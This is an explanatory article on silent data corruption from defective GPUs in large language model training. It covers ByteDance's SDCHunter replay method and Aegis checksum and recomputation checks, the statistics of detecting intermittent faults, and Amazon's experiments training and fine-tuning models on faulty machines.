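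A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Four of the 23 GPUs produced their first known error in matrix multiplication, four in a mixture-of-experts kernel and three in attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. The other 12 were split evenly among six other types of kernel, including scatter, averaging and normalization. A stress test that only multiplies matrices would leave out many of the operations that exposed these faults, although a single defective circuit may serve several of them.

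Zheng and colleagues repeated matrix multiplication in different number formats on four GPUs that had failed at it. The FP32 and FP64 versions, which use 32 and 64 bits per number, ran on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. The other versions ran on the tensor cores, which specialize in matrix multiplication.

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
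| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

All four defective GPUs gave correct results in BF16, the format that language model training typically uses for matrix multiplication, so a test in that format alone would have passed them all. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for high-precision arithmetic fail more often because they are larger and more complex. That is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it.

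Whether a defective GPU made errors could also depend on the input values. In a test of three GPUs, two made FP32 errors across the whole range of inputs, while the third failed only within certain bands. The third GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 on average, an error that later calculations could easily absorb.

Standard monitoring did not reveal the faults. The GPUs' ECC counts were unrelated to their silent errors, and their clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and status registers looked normal. One of the three GPUs got every FP64 result wrong and took 50 times as long as a healthy GPU, so an FP64 speed test would have exposed it. Finding the faults in the other two required checking their results.

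### How SDCHunter repeats the failed work

ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, starts when a training job shows an anomaly such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It then works through these steps:

1. **Reload and repeat.** It returns to a recent checkpoint and repeats the steps that led to the anomaly, with the same model, training data and kernels.
2. **Split the job in two.** It divides the model's replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same data. If replicas A to D form one half and E to H the other, A and E process the same text, as do B and F, and so on.
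3. **Compare hashes.** Hashes are short values like the checksums in Google's replays. SDCHunter hashes the tensors, or arrays of numbers, that pass from one pipeline stage to the next. If the hashes from A and E differ, one of those two replicas contains a fault.
4. **Break the tie.** A third copy of the calculation, on spare machines known to be healthy, shows whether A or E is wrong.
5. **Resume training.** The job continues from the last verified checkpoint without the faulty replica's machines.
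6. **Find the first wrong tensor.** Away from the main job, SDCHunter repeats the problem step on the suspect replica and a healthy one. It hashes every intermediate tensor, finds the first pair that differs, and looks up which kernel and GPU produced it.
7. **Confirm the defect.** Engineers run hardware tests on that GPU. If it passes, they repeat the original work until they can isolate a kernel that reproducibly fails.

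Because different GPUs perform the same calculation, this method can find a GPU that makes the same mistake every time, which a replay on the original GPU would miss. SDCHunter would fail only if every copy contained the same wrong value, which is very unlikely when defects are rare and independent.

Comparing losses would be simpler but much less sensitive. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10 percent of the values in a model's tensors by up to 10 percent, the loss at first differed by less than 5 percent. On a defective GPU, tensor values went wrong well before the loss changed. Moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs also changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so SDCHunter changes only the number of replicas and keeps the layout inside each one the same.

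In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the first phase slowed training by 1.1 to 3.9 percent. Hashing every intermediate tensor added 71 to 591 percent overhead, so SDCHunter does this only for the suspect group.

The first phase usually needs fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Finding the exact GPU takes less than another hour, while the job runs. The same investigations used to take several days. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs.

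A replay can still miss a fault if it leaves out the machine that caused it. Zhou and colleagues describe a silent error in a job running on 1,024 machines. The error disappeared when engineers repeated the job on 512 of them, because the defective machine was in the other half.

### The price of identical results

The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce identical bits, so ByteDance removes every source of variation it can. The training software records or regenerates random choices, such as the order of the data. ByteDance turns off the tuner that selects the fastest kernel, as Meta does for its replays. Its engineers have also rewritten kernels that added numbers in an unpredictable order.

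Network communication must also be deterministic. NVIDIA's communication library normally adapts to the available connections, so a failed network card can change the order in which GPUs add their gradients. ByteDance therefore keeps the communication method and number of channels constant.

These settings stay on throughout production training, because otherwise the replay would use different kernels from the ones that failed. Zheng and colleagues report that the settings change the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and reduce debugging time by 70 percent.

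The first of those figures is surprisingly low. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has ByteDance co-authors, measured how much determinism slows FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel. During the backward pass, which computes gradients, many parts of the GPU add to the same total. The fast version adds each contribution as it arrives, while the deterministic version adds them in a fixed order, so some parts have to wait. The deterministic version's throughput was up to 37.9 percent lower. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a similar maximum reduction for FlashAttention-3 and 25 percent for its successor.

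Those losses are the worst case and apply only to attention's backward pass. But a 37.9 percent drop in throughput means the work takes 61 percent longer. If the backward pass of attention normally took a tenth of each training step, the whole step would take 6 percent longer, about 600 times the 0.01 percent limit that Zheng and colleagues report. Their deterministic kernels may be much faster, or their baseline may already have included some of the slowdown. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast by reordering the work, so part of the slowdown is avoidable. An operator with standard kernels should still expect a slowdown of more than 0.01 percent.

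### Heavy instrumentation made errors rarer

To locate a fault exactly, engineers have to add measuring code to the program. More detailed measurements cover more of the calculation but slow it down:

| Where the software calculates hashes | Added running time | Coverage | Can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| When GPUs communicate | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and sometimes the kernel |
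| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, kernel and tensor |

Besides slowing the run, heavy instrumentation can change which errors appear. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors than before, but anomalies appeared that had not occurred in the original run, including NaNs. Their explanation is that the extra code changed the timing and scheduling of the work enough to hide the fault. A GPU that keeps pausing for measurements may also draw less power, which could matter for a defect that depends on voltage or heat, but the study did not test this.

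Measurement can hide software bugs too. When Zhou and colleagues made their tool wait for all GPU work to finish at each measurement, four of 20 known bugs no longer appeared.

SDCHunter's second phase is exposed to this effect because it hashes every tensor. A suspect GPU could fail in the lightly measured first phase and then behave correctly in the second, so passing the second phase is not enough reason to return it to service. Engineers could instead repeat the work with hashes around only a few kernels at a time, which would take more replays but disturb each one less.

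### How many replays are enough

Some defective GPUs fail on every replay of the work that exposed them. Others fail on as few as 0.000001 percent of replays, or one in a hundred million. If a GPU fails on a fraction p of replays, independently each time, the chance that it passes n replays in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, an engineer needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p for small p

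At a rate of one in a hundred million, that is 300 million replays. The next table gives the number of replays for several rates and the time they would take at ten seconds each.

| Share of replays with an error | Replays for 95% certainty | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 seconds |
| 2% | 150 | 25 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 0.000001% | 300 million | 95 years |

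*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that matches the 2 percent row. A small language model ran 50 times on a defective GPU at ByteDance, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, an engineer who stopped after ten runs would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no error.

Adding healthy GPUs doesn't shorten the test, because only runs on the suspect GPU can expose its fault. Engineers can practically shorten it only by shortening the replay. If they can reduce the failing work to a single one-millisecond kernel, 300 million repetitions take about three and a half days. The lowest rates in the study almost certainly came from short tests like this, since even a hundred million ten-second replays would have taken 32 years.

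The 100-step replay in SDCHunter's first phase has a 95 percent chance of catching a fault only if the fault appears in at least 3 percent of steps. At one in a hundred million per step, the chance would be one in a million. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they found their rarest faults in so few steps. The rate may refer to a single kernel, which might run thousands of times in each step. Engineers may also have needed many attempts, or found those GPUs in some other way and measured their error rates afterwards.

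Diagnosing rare faults with whole training runs takes a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues estimate that under ByteDance's older replay method, diagnosing a fault with an error rate of 1 percent takes the equivalent of 2.9 percent of a full training run. At 0.1 percent it takes 29 percent, and at 0.01 percent it takes nearly three full runs, so discarding every suspect machine would be cheaper.

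### Testing the 100 percent coverage figure

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on defective GPUs from production. They published only percentages, but all are multiples of 2.5, which fits a sample of 40. The last column gives the counts assuming that sample size.

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel, Meta's analysis of exceptions | 17.5% | 7 |
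| GPU-Burn, a matrix multiplication stress test | 20% | 8 |
| Monitoring the loss and the size of gradients | 25% | 10 |
| NVIDIA's hardware diagnostics | 30% | 12 |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% | 15 |
| Monitoring the optimizer's stored values for impossible sizes | 50% | 20 |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 40 |

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production, so the sample very probably consists of those same GPUs. If so, it could not have scored less than 100 percent, and the score does not measure recall, because the sample leaves out any defective GPU that SDCHunter missed. Even if the 40 GPUs had come from an independent source, a perfect score would show only that recall was probably above 93 percent.

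NVIDIA's diagnostics missed 28 of 40 GPUs that corrupted training, so a pass is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. Zhou and colleagues similarly found 21 machines with silent errors that had all passed vendor checks before their jobs began. But the diagnostics probably catch more defective GPUs in general than the 30 percent they caught here, because such checks had already removed the easily detected ones. Wan and colleagues put the recall of NVIDIA's EUD at 70 percent.

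Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on which GPUs SDCHunter had already found. They deliberately changed tensor values during training, so they knew about every fault. SDCHunter detected 91 percent of the faults, after three steps on average. Monitoring the loss detected 16 percent and took 127 steps. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why SDCHunter missed the other 9 percent, but rounding or normalization might have removed some errors before they reached a pipeline boundary, where SDCHunter calculates its hashes.

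An intermittent fault is less likely to be detected, because the error must first occur during the replay. A fault that appears in 1 percent of steps has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 steps. If SDCHunter catches 91 percent of the errors that occur, it has about a 58 percent chance of finding this fault. A longer replay would raise that chance.

The deliberate errors may also differ from real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data center GPU, which is much closer to the hardware than changing values in software. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 51 percent of the wrong values were zeros. Another 48 percent were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits, usually more than one. Only 1 percent were NaNs or infinities, the values that simple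 software checks detect.

The damage depended heavily on where the defect was. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output from one of the GPU's processing units, usually by leaving zeros in place of results. Faults in the arithmetic units tended to corrupt fewer values, often at regular intervals in memory. A test that changes values at random would not reproduce these patterns. However, Tung and colleagues simulated defects that are always present, while many of ByteDance's GPUs failed only occasionally, so their percentages may not match ByteDance's faults either.

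Hashes should detect most of these patterns equally well, because almost any changed bit produces a different hash. The pattern matters more for methods that look for unusual values. It also affects whether an error survives until SDCHunter calculates the next hash, because a block of zeros is much more likely to survive than a small change in one number.

### Whether a replay needs the real model

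SDCHunter needs access to the workload because it runs inside the training software and loads the real checkpoint and training data. The replay has to use the model's weights, but the engineers who compare hashes don't have to see them.

ByteDance also has a test that avoids this. Wan and colleagues describe a reference model with the real model's general structure but preset weights. Each machine trains it for one step on fixed input, and any machine whose output differs from the others is suspect. The test requires access to the host but not to the real model. Wan and colleagues don't report what share of defective GPUs it finds, and a single step may miss an intermittent fault.

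Zheng and colleagues rejected a smaller diagnostic model, arguing that it would use different kernels and input values and so miss the rarest faults. Their evidence clearly favors production workloads over generic stress tests. But they did not test a full-size copy of the training program with harmless weights and data. Such a copy could run the same kernels in nearly the same order and would differ mainly in its numbers, though at least one of their GPUs failed only for certain values. It is unknown how many of the 40 GPUs would have failed on the copy. An owner who wants to keep engineers away from the weights would need that figure to judge how many defective GPUs the restriction would leave undetected.

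The same choice comes up when an operator returns a GPU to its manufacturer. Zheng and colleagues advise operators to keep the exact workload that triggered the alert and use it to confirm rare faults. That workload may include real weights and training data, which the owner might not want to share. Without it, the manufacturer may find nothing wrong, since most of these GPUs passed the manufacturer's own diagnostics. If engineers can first reduce the failure to one kernel and a few input tensors, they have much less to disclose.

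## ByteDance's checks inside running training jobs

SDCHunter starts a replay only after something has visibly gone wrong. Another ByteDance system, Aegis, looks for silent errors while a job appears to run normally. It checks selected calculations as the GPUs finish them, then confirms suspicious results when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Lei and colleagues published its design and results in July 2026.

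### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the computing in language model training is matrix multiplication, and a checksum can test the result without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

1. Multiply A by B. The result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
2. Sum each row of the result, which gives 41 and 93.
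3. Sum each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
4. Multiply A by those two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Steps 2 and 4 must agree. If a defective GPU returns 58 instead of 50, the second row of the result adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the mismatch shows that the error is in that row. Two errors in the same row cancel only if they are equal and opposite.

For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, the main calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 17 million.

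A second checksum can also find the column. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) computes it by counting the first column once, the second twice and so on. In the example, the second row should then add up to 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but it adds up to 159. Dividing this difference of 16 by the first difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. Instead of correcting errors this way, Aegis reports the GPU so that the operator can remove it and restart the job from a checkpoint.

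### Why rounding hides errors

The two sums agree exactly for whole numbers, but rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the software needs a threshold for treating a difference as suspicious.

The BF16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it can represent only multiples of 8, so a GPU stores 1,027 as 1,024. In a row of 4,096 numbers of this size, the rounding errors typically add up to about 150. If a defective GPU changes one number by 50, the change is too small to tell apart from rounding error in the checksum.

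The traditional limit comes from a mathematical bound on rounding error that holds only if the number of terms times the format's rounding unit is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit FP32 but about 32 in BF16. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, therefore ran their checksum test in FP32. Even then, the test raised frequent alarms on only one of 15 faulty machines.

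An operator can instead measure the rounding differences on healthy hardware. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, did this with 20,000 BF16 multiplications on one GPU and set the limit to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 76 percent of single-bit flips in the exponent, below the 90 percent target Khosla had set before collecting data. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the three lowest bits of the fraction.

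Aegis reduces the rounding error by calculating its checksum from FP32 totals, before the GPU rounds them to BF16. A GPU's matrix units usually multiply BF16 numbers but add the products in FP32, and they round to BF16 only when they store the result. FP32 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are only about 0.0001 apart, so rounding each number in the row adds an error of about 0.002 instead of 150. The long additions also cause some rounding, so the practical gain is smaller.

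Lei and colleagues measured that gain by inserting errors of different sizes during training. They expressed each size as a multiple of the typical FP32 checksum difference on healthy hardware.

| Size of the inserted error | Found with BF16 checksums | Found with FP32 checksums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × typical difference | 0% | 98% |
| 10 × | 19% | 100% |
| 100 × | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 × | 84% | 100% |
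| 10,000 × | 100% | 100% |

The BF16 checksums were equally reliable only when errors were about 10,000 times as large. Gao and colleagues independently found a gain of about 1,000 times for FP16, and their measurements imply a gain of about 8,000 times for BF16. In production, ByteDance never located a silent error with BF16 checksums.

Engineers have to modify the multiplication kernel to read the FP32 totals. A checksum of those totals also can't detect errors that occur later, when the GPU rounds the result or writes it to memory.

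### A check for attention

Attention combines several matrix multiplications with other operations, and Aegis covers many of them with one check. For each token, the model calculates weights that add up to 1 and determine how much that token draws on every other token. Training uses the same weights to distribute gradients back among the tokens, so the total gradient should stay the same.

Suppose token 1 has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, token 2 has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and their incoming gradients are 10 and 20. The outgoing gradients are:

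- 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 15
- 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 15

Both pairs add up to 30. If a defective GPU changes the 0.7 weight to 0.9, the outgoing total becomes 32. The check would miss an error that moved weight from one token to another without changing the sum, such as changing 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4.

### Results that training computes twice

The second method uses calculations that training already repeats. In the forward pass, the model processes text and produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs to compute gradients. Storing all the activations would take too much memory, so training software often discards some and recomputes them when needed.

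With deterministic software, the original and recomputed activations should have identical bits. Aegis reduces each set to a short fingerprint, in which a bit is 1 if an odd number of values have a 1 in that position. For the values 1011, 0110 and 0011, the fingerprint is 1110. If the second value becomes 0111, the fingerprint changes to 1111. If two values flipped in the same position, the flips would cancel and the fingerprint would stay the same.

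Rounding therefore causes no false alarms here. The method also covers operations other than matrix multiplication, such as normalization. Aegis usually needs to check only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations, because an earlier error changes the later results.

Both calculations run on the same GPU, however, so the comparison misses any fault that produces the same wrong bits twice. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent, but their method may have selected for intermittent faults. SDCHunter, which compares different GPUs, found some GPUs that failed on every replay.

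The errors can vary too. Engineers repeated a multiplication 920,000 times on one GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the engineers scaled the inputs up or down, errors appeared only in certain ranges.

### Confirming a suspicious result in idle time

When a checksum difference exceeds the limit, Aegis saves the row with the largest difference and its input, and queues a verification task. It later repeats that part of the calculation and compares the bits. If they match, it treats the difference as rounding.

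Aegis runs most of its queued repeats during the waits that pipeline parallelism creates, when one group of GPUs needs data from another. It reserves a short period at the end of each training step for any that remain.

This second step limits the harm from false alarms, so Aegis can set a lower limit than a system that has to act on every alarm. It adjusts the limit during training, for example by doubling it after a suspicious result and halving it after a quiet period. The repeats appear to run on the GPU that did the original work, so an error that recurs exactly could pass this test as well.

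Aegis also compares checksum differences across the model's replicas. If one replica's difference is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile, Aegis issues a warning but does not confirm an error.

In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking row sums slowed training by about 1.6 percent on average. Extending the checks to the multiplications that produce weight gradients raised this to about 2.4 percent. In production, ByteDance checks only a random sample of matrix multiplications and attention operations, which keeps the slowdown to 0.86 percent on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. The checks can therefore miss an intermittent error in a multiplication outside the sample.

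### 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance ran Aegis for 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs running for almost five months. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Count | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption incidents | 18 | 0.51 |
| Incidents that caused a visible training failure | 3 | 0.09 |
| Defective GPUs | 13 | 0.37 |

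At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. With only 18 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.8 per million GPU-hours.

Suspected silent corruption interrupted Llama 3 training 0.28 times per million GPU-hours. That rate includes only errors that stopped the job, so the closest comparison in ByteDance's data is its rate of 0.09 for visible failures. Both rates are based on very few events. If five in six incidents had stayed hidden in the Llama 3 run, as at ByteDance, Meta would have missed about 30. That estimate may be too high, because Aegis let ByteDance return to a checkpoint before some errors could become visible failures.

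The repeated calculations exposed 12 of the 18 incidents, while the checksums and replica comparisons exposed six. Aegis ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, so the lower count doesn't mean that checksums are less sensitive.

ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to removing defective GPUs. That is plausible, but even if the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The rate is unlikely to fall to zero, because many GPUs in SDCHunter's records first produced errors after months in service.

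The 0.86 percent slowdown used roughly 300,000 GPU-hours over the deployment, or about 17,000 per incident, which is equivalent to stopping a 10,000-GPU job for 1 hour and 40 minutes each time. Wan and colleagues report that ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to resolve failures involving NaNs. On these figures, Aegis would use more GPU time than it saved if it only shortened visible failures. Its main benefit is finding errors that could otherwise damage a model or force engineers to discard weeks of training.

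### Three faults that were hard to find

In one defective GPU's output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the wrong values recurred at fixed intervals, mostly in groups of four. Engineers added an instruction that recorded which part of the chip had calculated each wrong value, and they traced every error to the matrix circuits of execution unit 94. The vector circuits in the same unit gave correct results for the same inputs.

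The failing calculation used BF16 inputs, but the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested in several formats all gave correct BF16 results. A test that skips BF16 because of that small sample could miss faults like this one.

On another GPU, one bit of a saved FP32 value flipped in memory between the forward and backward passes. Aegis detected the error because the recomputed result no longer matched the original. ECC should correct a single flipped bit, but it neither corrected nor reported this one.

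Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC failed. The bit may instead have flipped just outside the protected memory, for example on the way in, before the memory calculated its check bits. The case conflicts with the SDCHunter study by Zheng and colleagues, who rule out ECC-protected memory as a source of silent errors in ByteDance's incidents. Even one exception is a good reason to check data held in memory as well as new calculations.

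In another case, a diagnostic tool reported a memory fault on a GPU that corrupted training. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later the corruption returned, Aegis detected it, and the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault.

Operators often reboot a machine before testing it, and this case shows how the reboot can hide a defect. It would be safer to test a suspect GPU before rebooting the machine and to keep the GPU's fault history afterwards. A clean test after a reboot is weak evidence that the GPU is fixed, especially if nobody has replaced any hardware.

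Every incident that Aegis detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. This suggests lasting defects rather than random bit flips.

### Why estimates of vendor test recall differ

ByteDance's three studies give very different figures for how many defective GPUs the vendor's tests find:

| Study | GPUs tested | Share found |
|---|---|---|
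| Wan and colleagues | Defective GPUs in production; number not published | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Probably the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had found | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | GPUs in eight machines with earlier silent errors | 25% (2 of 8) |

The last result is unlikely to be due to chance, because a test that caught 70 percent of GPUs like these would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1 percent of the time.

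Lei and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to earlier screening, because their eight GPUs had all passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster. Suppose a fleet receives 100 defective GPUs and the first test catches 70. The other 30 enter service. Repeating the test might catch eight of them, because some faults are intermittent and others get worse. The test's recall would then be 70 percent among all defective GPUs and 27 percent among those that escaped the first test.

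This explanation fits the numbers, but Wan and colleagues don't report whether their GPUs had passed the same screening. Better detection may also have lowered the vendor test's recall, which is the share of known defective GPUs that the test catches. Aegis and SDCHunter probably found subtler faults than ByteDance's earlier methods could, and the same test would then miss more of the GPUs known to be defective.

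The three studies may not have used the same test. The first two evaluated NVIDIA's diagnostics, but Lei and colleagues don't name the GPU model or vendor in the eight machines. The instruction that failed on the GPU with the faulty matrix circuits matches one in GPUOpen's *How to accelerate AI applications on RDNA 3 using WMMA*, a programming guide for AMD GPUs, so at least some of the eight machines may have used AMD hardware.

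The lower figures are more relevant to a GPU that has already passed screening and is later suspected of being faulty. The 70 percent figure may be a better guide for new hardware, although it comes from production.

Aegis detected errors on all eight machines when engineers ran a training job ten times on each. This is not an independent measure of its recall, because Aegis had probably already found many of these machines. No individual check detected errors on all eight, which supports combining them.

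Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's EUD sometimes flagged healthy machines as faulty. In one case, running EUD removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock frequency, and the next training job ran more slowly.

### The GPU that Aegis missed

ByteDance looked for errors that Aegis had missed by periodically repeating deterministic training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes and NaNs. It found one more defective GPU, whose error occurred outside the main Transformer layers, where Aegis had no checks.

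Aegis found 13 of 14 known defective GPUs, or 93 percent. Its true recall may be lower, because the other checks could also have missed a rare fault. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out undetected errors.

Some warnings also remain unresolved. The comparison between replicas produced 21:

- Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce.
- Six came from one GPU over a month, but offline tests found nothing wrong with it.
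- Three came from different GPUs early in training, when a model's values can be unusual, and were probably false alarms.

The published breakdown leaves one warning unexplained. The GPU with six warnings may well be defective, but engineers have no confirmed error to show the manufacturer.

Aegis also detected no silent errors in communication between GPUs. Lei and colleagues suggest that the links are better protected than arithmetic circuits because they have their own error checks. However, Aegis checks calculations and stored results, so it provides only limited evidence about communication. It also doesn't check some simple operations that process one value at a time.

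A mismatch can also have a software cause. In one incident, the training program read invalid data and then wrote outside its assigned memory, which changed a recomputed result. Engineers therefore need to investigate even a confirmed mismatch before blaming the GPU.

### Access to the model

Aegis needs access to the workload because it runs inside the training software and modifies some of that software's kernels. Its verification tasks contain pieces of the model's activations and use the weights already in GPU memory.

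The people who receive Aegis's reports need much less data than Aegis uses. A report could identify the GPU, the operation and the position of the error without including any model data. A job's owner could let Aegis run inside a protected job and share only these reports with hardware staff. The staff could remove the GPU based on a report, but they might still need the original inputs to reproduce the fault.

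## Amazon's experiments on faulty training machines

Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected at ByteDance, 15 caused no visible training failure. Operators can't easily tell whether such hidden errors in production jobs made the finished model worse, because they rarely train the same model again on healthy hardware. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a team mostly from Amazon Web Services made this comparison on a small scale, training the same language models on 15 machines with silent data corruption and on healthy machines.

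The faulty machines came from a cloud provider, presumably Amazon, and had failed its production tests. These tests cover communication, heavy computation and a short training run with known results. Some had passed at first and failed only after use in training. The paper calls the chips "accelerators" without naming them, so the results may not carry over exactly to GPUs. The team had no physical access to the machines and could not find out which parts were defective.

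### Keeping two machines in step

The team used XLA, a compiler that fixes the order of a program's instructions. All healthy machines then gave identical bits, so any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its hardware. But one early error changes every later number, which makes it hard to separate new errors from the consequences of old ones. Ma and colleagues therefore corrected the faulty machine at different points:

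| Level studied | What the healthy machine sent to the faulty one | Model and length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single computations | The correct result after each attention or feed-forward block | About 4 billion weights, 4,500 steps |
| One optimizer step | The correct weights after each step | About 8 billion weights, 2,500 steps |
| Full training period | Nothing | About 8 billion weights, 2,500 steps |

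A feed-forward block processes each token separately after attention has combined information from several tokens. Suppose two consecutive blocks should return 4 and 6, but the faulty machine returns 5 for the first. The healthy machine records the error and replaces the 5 with 4 before the second block starts. If the second block then returns 6, only the first one failed.

### Errors in single computations and single steps

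Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in single computations. On the worst one, 2.9 percent of the numbers that attention produced in the forward pass were wrong, compared with 0.5 percent on the next worst. On the others, the average error rate was below 0.02 percent for every type of computation. The errors often came in bursts, with long periods of correct results between them.

In the worst case, wrong values in one machine's backward pass differed from the correct ones by an average factor of nearly 10 trillion. A value with such a large relative error can still be small in absolute terms. If the correct gradient is 10⁻¹⁵ and the machine returns 0.01, the result is 10 trillion times too large but may be no bigger than many ordinary gradients.

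This may help explain why the errors had little effect on a whole optimizer step, in which the training software uses the gradients to update the weights. The faulty gradient differed from the correct one by at most 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's size, and on most machines the difference never exceeded 2 percent.

All 15 machines made at least tiny errors in this second experiment, including the three that had made none in the first. Another machine, which had seldom failed before, produced a wrong gradient at every step. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constant checking in the first experiment left the chips less busy and the defects less likely to appear. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added heavy instrumentation to ByteDance's defective GPUs. The second experiment also used a larger model and larger batches, so the checking may not be the only reason for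 the difference.

### Weights that drift while the loss looks normal

When the machines trained without any correction, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on a healthy one, but the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy model, usually from the start. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until step 450, when the first error evidently occurred, and then drifted quickly.

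Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly starts the drift, and that once two models differ slightly, training itself pushes them further apart.

If that is right, the amount of drift is a poor measure of damage. Models trained on two healthy machines that round numbers differently would probably drift apart too, and both could be equally good. The pretraining experiment did not include such a comparison. It was also short, at about 2.6 billion tokens, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that loss spikes might appear in longer runs or larger models.

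### Two fine-tuned models that failed completely

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. With 15 faulty machines, this gave 90 models to compare with the healthy versions:

- 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy model.
- 60 gave some different answers but had similar accuracy. The largest drop was 2.8 percentage points, and several models did better than the healthy one.
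- Two scored zero.

For comparison, the team also fine-tuned a model on a healthy machine with the training data in a different order. The paper concludes that hardware errors changed no more answers than this reordering did. Most of the results support this, but on one set of science questions, reordering changed 14.6 percent of answers, while errors on six faulty machines changed more, up to 21.5 percent. The models from all six machines were still more accurate on those questions than the healthy model.

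Both models that scored zero came from the same machine, Node 6. On one of the two tasks, a reading test called CosmosQA, the loss spiked too near the end of training for the model to recover. Two other machines had spikes earlier in the same task, and their models recovered to about 90 percent accuracy. Guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers.

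Node 6 had not looked especially dangerous in the first experiment, where only about two in a billion of its attention results were wrong. The machine that got 2.9 percent wrong in that experiment produced no failed model. An operator therefore can't judge the risk from a machine's error rate alone.

Because the loss can look normal for so long, Ma and colleagues recommend repeating some of the computation. At each step, a spare replica could repeat another replica's calculations and compare the gradients, checking each replica in turn. In a job with 128 replicas, this would add less than 1 percent to the total computation, but each replica would be checked only once every 128 steps, so an intermittent fault could easily occur between checks and be missed.

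### Training settings that increase the damage

In a follow-up, Amazon trained smaller models on 12 faulty machines and varied settings including the learning rate and β₂. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step, and β₂ controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates. In the table, "clearly worse" means that a machine's final loss was more than 0.5 percent above the healthy result.

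| Setting | Final loss on a healthy machine | Worst result on a faulty machine | Machines clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| Ten times the learning rate | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| Longer optimizer memory (β₂ of 0.999 instead of 0.95) | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |
| Ten times the learning rate, starting from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 | 2.607 | 0.05% higher | 0 |

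The high learning rate gave a better model on healthy hardware but made training much more fragile on faulty hardware. Most of that risk came early in training, and the same faulty machines did almost no harm when they started after learning rate warmup from a healthy machine's checkpoint. But a second test from a healthy checkpoint, with a different learning rate and β₂, still produced loss spikes on many machines.

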